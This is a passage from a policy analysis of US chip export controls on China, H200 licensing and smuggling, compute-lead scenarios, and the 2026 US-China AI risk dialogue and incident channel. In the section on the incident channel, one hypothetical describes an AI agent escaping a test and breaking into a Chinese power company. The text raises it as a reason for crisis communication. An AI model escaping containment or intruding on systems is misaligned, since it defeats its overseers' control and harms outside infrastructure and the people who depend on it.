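The same thing happened with the stronger H200. Trump approved licensed sales in December 2025, and BIS set the conditions in January 2026. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let companies accept some of the conditions, such as revealing their customers. By late February, Washington had not approved any exports.

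In DigiChina's May 2026 forum on the Beijing summit, Lizzi C. Lee attributed Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 to a contest inside the Chinese government. Security hawks distrust American chips and will accept them only as a short-term bridge while China builds its own industry. Development boosters want Chinese AI firms to have the compute they are asking for, especially for work that Chinese chips can't yet do. If Beijing did let the H200 in, Lee said, it might be because leaders now felt that Chinese chipmakers could survive the competition, or because the shortage had left them no choice. She proposed to judge by how many chips arrived and what companies used them for.

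Beijing relented in July. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying committed to self-sufficiency. A few days later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

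ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Those chips are supposed to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

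So the boosters got an opening, mostly on the hawks' terms. Of Lee's two explanations, the shortage fits better, because Huawei admitted a month later that it could not meet demand. Her test of end uses is still unresolved.

The H200 also ties Chinese AI to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chip. Feifei Hung, an affiliated researcher at the Center, argued in the same DigiChina forum that Taiwan is losing room to maneuver with both powers, as China reduces its dependence on Taiwanese chips and Washington treats the island's security as negotiable. Taiwan keeps TSMC's most advanced processes at home, but Hung thinks controlling the technology does not give Taipei a say in how the two powers bargain over it.

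### Rented and smuggled chips

The November 2026 rule on remote access now applies to Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. A data center's chips need a license once it provides these companies with more than a set amount of compute, which is less than one percent of ByteDance's or Tencent's H200 allowance.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centers that pool their work over a network count as one. An operator that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a license. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license or face restrictions on future supplies. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

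The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and returned later that month. He says Nvidia complied with the export controls.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes how the affair has fed a wider argument over whether Washington does enough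 to keep the best US chips out of China.

The research firm SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. In late 2024, Triolo thought the number of diverted chips was small and unlikely to meet the needs of a developer training large models.

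*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the estimate with trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

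Most of that mismatch could be legal trade, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence of diversion, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, about as much as a server full of AI chips. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, so the public figures support large-scale diversion but only a fraction of the million. The rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

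Some diverted chips have reached the kind of user the controls were designed to stop. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, reports on procurement records showing H200s at a university with close ties to military research. Gill and Lee warned in 2023 that small purchases for military purposes would be the hardest to prevent.

The November rule is already having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that a gap remains because Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

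### What strict enforcement would change

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would change the ratio of total compute installed in the United States to total compute available to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be.

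| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium says strict enforcement would double the American compute lead in 2027, from 6x to 12x. If the American total stays about the same, Chinese firms would lose roughly half their compute, which means that about half of what they would otherwise have must come from smuggled, rented or licensed American chips. This weakens Triolo's claim that Chinese progress shows the controls don't work, since the controls have never been tight enough to test it. It supports Gill and Lee's view that chip restrictions could hold back China's AI sector despite leaks.

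The figures for 2030 support Triolo's argument better. Under strict enforcement, the American lead could be anywhere from 5x to 17x, depending on how many chips China can make for itself. If he is right that tighter controls are what push Chinese chipmakers to succeed, strict enforcement leads to the 5x in the last column and a transactional policy leads to the 5x in the column before it, so Washington would have gained nothing by 2030. If Weinstein is right that China is already going as fast as it can, Chinese output will be the same under either policy, and strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both cases. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so it is worth comparing restricted and unrestricted machines.

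Even on Triolo's assumption, the United States would have a much larger lead in 2027. How much that lead matters depends on what AI can do by then. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favor tight controls think it could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, in which case the next two years matter most. Jensen Huang and others expect a more gradual effect, so they consider the countries' positions in 2030 more important.

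All of these numbers are scenarios, and the short gap between Chinese and American models shows that a lead in compute doesn't produce a proportional lead in ability. Rhodium expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. But it considers ending smuggling and unregulated rental necessary under either policy. That is a problem for Triolo's proposal to stop pursuing smuggled H200s, since a sliding scale also needs a limit that is enforced against smugglers.

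## Talks on AI risk alongside the controls, May to December 2026

### From Geneva to Mythos

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had met only once to discuss the risks of AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Officials then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article about Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

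A new American model made the subject more urgent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their own software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. A model like this can look for flaws in a program and write code that exploits them, so attackers can use it to break in unless defenders use it to fix the flaws first.

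Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit that Chinese officials initially dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later became concerned about what such models could do to China. Their suspicion of hype was partly fair. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

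Lee thinks Mythos was at least part of the reason AI safety gained momentum just before the summit. But Chinese interest in talks predated Mythos. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Mythos added a concrete example, which the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited in an essay published on the first day of Trump's visit.

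### Why Beijing might cooperate

Lee argued that Beijing had its own reason to cooperate. An American company could build a powerful hacking tool and keep it from China. Chinese engineers then could not use it to find weak points in their telecoms, infrastructure and logistics networks before someone who had the tool exploited them. Lee therefore expected Beijing to support an agreement on best practices covering misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication.

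She also expected Beijing to keep moving fast. It sees AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules for them while speeding up their deployment. By Lee's reasoning, Beijing should find a hotline for incidents much easier to accept than a duty to test agents for months before release, because a hotline would hardly slow their deployment.

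This argument does not depend on the chip controls. If a chip shortage leaves China further behind in such tools, China has more to fear from them, so Beijing could have a reason to talk even while Washington tightens the controls.

In his essay on the controls, written before the release of Mythos, Paul Triolo suggested that Beijing would be more willing to discuss AI governance if Washington narrowed its definition of national security. He thinks broad controls give Beijing the impression that American concern about AI is a pretext for slowing China's economy, and that they strengthen Chinese hardliners who want to cut ties with American technology.

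Some Chinese writing supports Triolo. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the summit that the two countries should exchange information about incidents and testing methods, but that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. Her comments are good evidence that the suspicion exists, but weaker evidence that Beijing would agree to more if Washington narrowed the controls. Triolo gives no example of such a trade.

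In a second proposal, made in the DigiChina forum after Mythos, Triolo said Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models, so that shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure do not leave out a major country. He did not say how this would work. The difficulty is that a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. American organizations could instead run the model on open-source software that both countries use and publish the fixes. Washington would not have to hand over a hacking tool, but software written in China would go unchecked.

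### The case for slowing China too

Supporters of tight chip controls can also defend them on safety grounds. Suppose American labs wanted to hold back their next models for a year to make them safer, and Chinese developers were six months behind. The Chinese developers would catch up halfway through the year, and Washington would face strong pressure to let the labs resume. With an eighteen-month lead, the labs could finish the pause and still be ahead. On this view, slowing frontier AI safely requires slowing China as well, so looser chip controls are a safety risk.

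Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American compute lead in 2027, which suggests that Washington could gain some of this time. A longer lead would make a pause possible, but the labs could just as well use it to build more powerful models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An American pause would also do nothing to prevent accidents with Chinese models.

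The alternative is for both countries to slow down together. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, was skeptical of this in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit. Kimmel called one such scenario, Plan A, "wide-eyed". Under Plan A, the two countries declare their compute and agree to pause AI training by 2029. China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. Chinese state media already accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

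Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from behind. If Beijing treats AI the same way, controls that keep China behind also delay the point at which it would accept limits. Tighter controls might therefore prevent a verifiable agreement that the two countries could otherwise reach before AI becomes much more dangerous. If no such agreement is possible in that time, though, a bigger lead may be the only way for the United States to slow down without being overtaken.

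Accident alerts are a much smaller request. They don't require China to stop developing anything or accept second place, so even people who want tight controls can support them.

### What former negotiators expect

Even modest agreements with China have a poor record. Kimmel gives several examples:

- In 2015, the two governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to help their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.
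- In 2022, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
- In 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone line set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

Kimmel then asked 13 people what an official AI dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety in "Track II" talks, unofficial meetings between experts. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, counts 12 Track II talks between China and the West.

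Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make real progress, and again for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

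When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the danger that AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- controls on what models can do in biology;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- nuclear risk.

The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. With only seven officials, one person changing a rating by two points would move their average by almost 0.3, so the exact order of the topics means little. The poll also cannot establish what Beijing would accept, because it covered former American officials and Track II participants. The difference between the two groups is more believable because it ran in the same direction on nearly every topic and because the officials had seen earlier agreements fail.

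Their rating for open-source software is encouraging for Triolo because repairing shared software is similar to his idea of a defensive umbrella. But Kimmel warns that it would require close cooperation.

Hawks in Washington also object that Beijing gives up very little in talks and often benefits from dragging them out. They worry, too, that the two governments mean different things by the same words. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Kimmel considers these fair points but still sees dangers that both countries would want to reduce. Unlike Triolo, who connects AI risk with export controls, Kimmel would leave the controls to the existing economic talks.

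### The dialogue and the incident channel

After the May summit, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. In 2024, Qiheng Chen had urged cooperation on a similar problem, among others. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by about mid-July.

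The US and China started talks on AI risk in September. At trade talks in New York on September 20, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and he left chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

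Xi visited Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published nearly identical statements saying they would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

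Even so, the statements used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the American term. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but negotiators will have to define terms that are much harder to pin down, such as "serious incident".

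Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had given a good reason for such a channel in May, when she warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might respond as if Washington had ordered it. A prompt warning could prevent that if someone in Beijing answered and believed it.

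The channel was still only an outline in early October. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had been short of time and had left the specifics for November. According to its article, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they still had to agree on a definition of a major risk and on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. They also had to decide what would happen if one government failed to report.

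On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they were still establishing the incident channel, Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

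In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the two countries' AI dialogue met that month. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. In that article, Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

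The New York meeting in September is the only confirmed session of the new dialogue. The two sides have agreed to set up the incident channel, but its start date is not known. This is modest progress for seven months, but it fits Lee's account of what Beijing wants. Beijing accepted the channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, and crisis communication was one of the three subjects on which Lee expected it to cooperate. On misuse and cyberattacks, the September statements contain only a promise of a general exchange of views.

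### A new control before a summit

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips. The timing is a rough test of whether new controls stop the talks. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Xi also asked for cooperation on AI safety on the day the rule took effect.

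The episode counts against the idea that Beijing walks away from talks whenever Washington adds a control. Triolo said only that narrower controls could make Beijing more willing to cooperate. Leaders can still meet while their officials become less willing to share anything useful. Xi was hosting the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, so canceling a meeting with Trump would have been unusually embarrassing. Beijing may still retaliate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expects the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

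Earlier events don't settle the question either. Beijing had discussed AI risk under export controls before. The Geneva meeting took place after two rounds of chip controls, and the nuclear agreement came a few weeks before the third. But the talks resumed in 2026 after Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule and approved H200 sales, which fits Triolo's argument. By then the United States had also changed presidents, the two countries had agreed to a truce, and Anthropic had built Mythos, so it is hard to tell how much the looser controls contributed.

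The choice of negotiators may be a bigger risk to the dialogue than any single chip rule. Bessent and He handle both the trade truce and the AI talks, so a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could also stop work on the incident channel, just as Pelosi's trip to Taiwan stopped climate talks. Keeping export controls off the AI agenda, as Kimmel recommends, would not prevent that.
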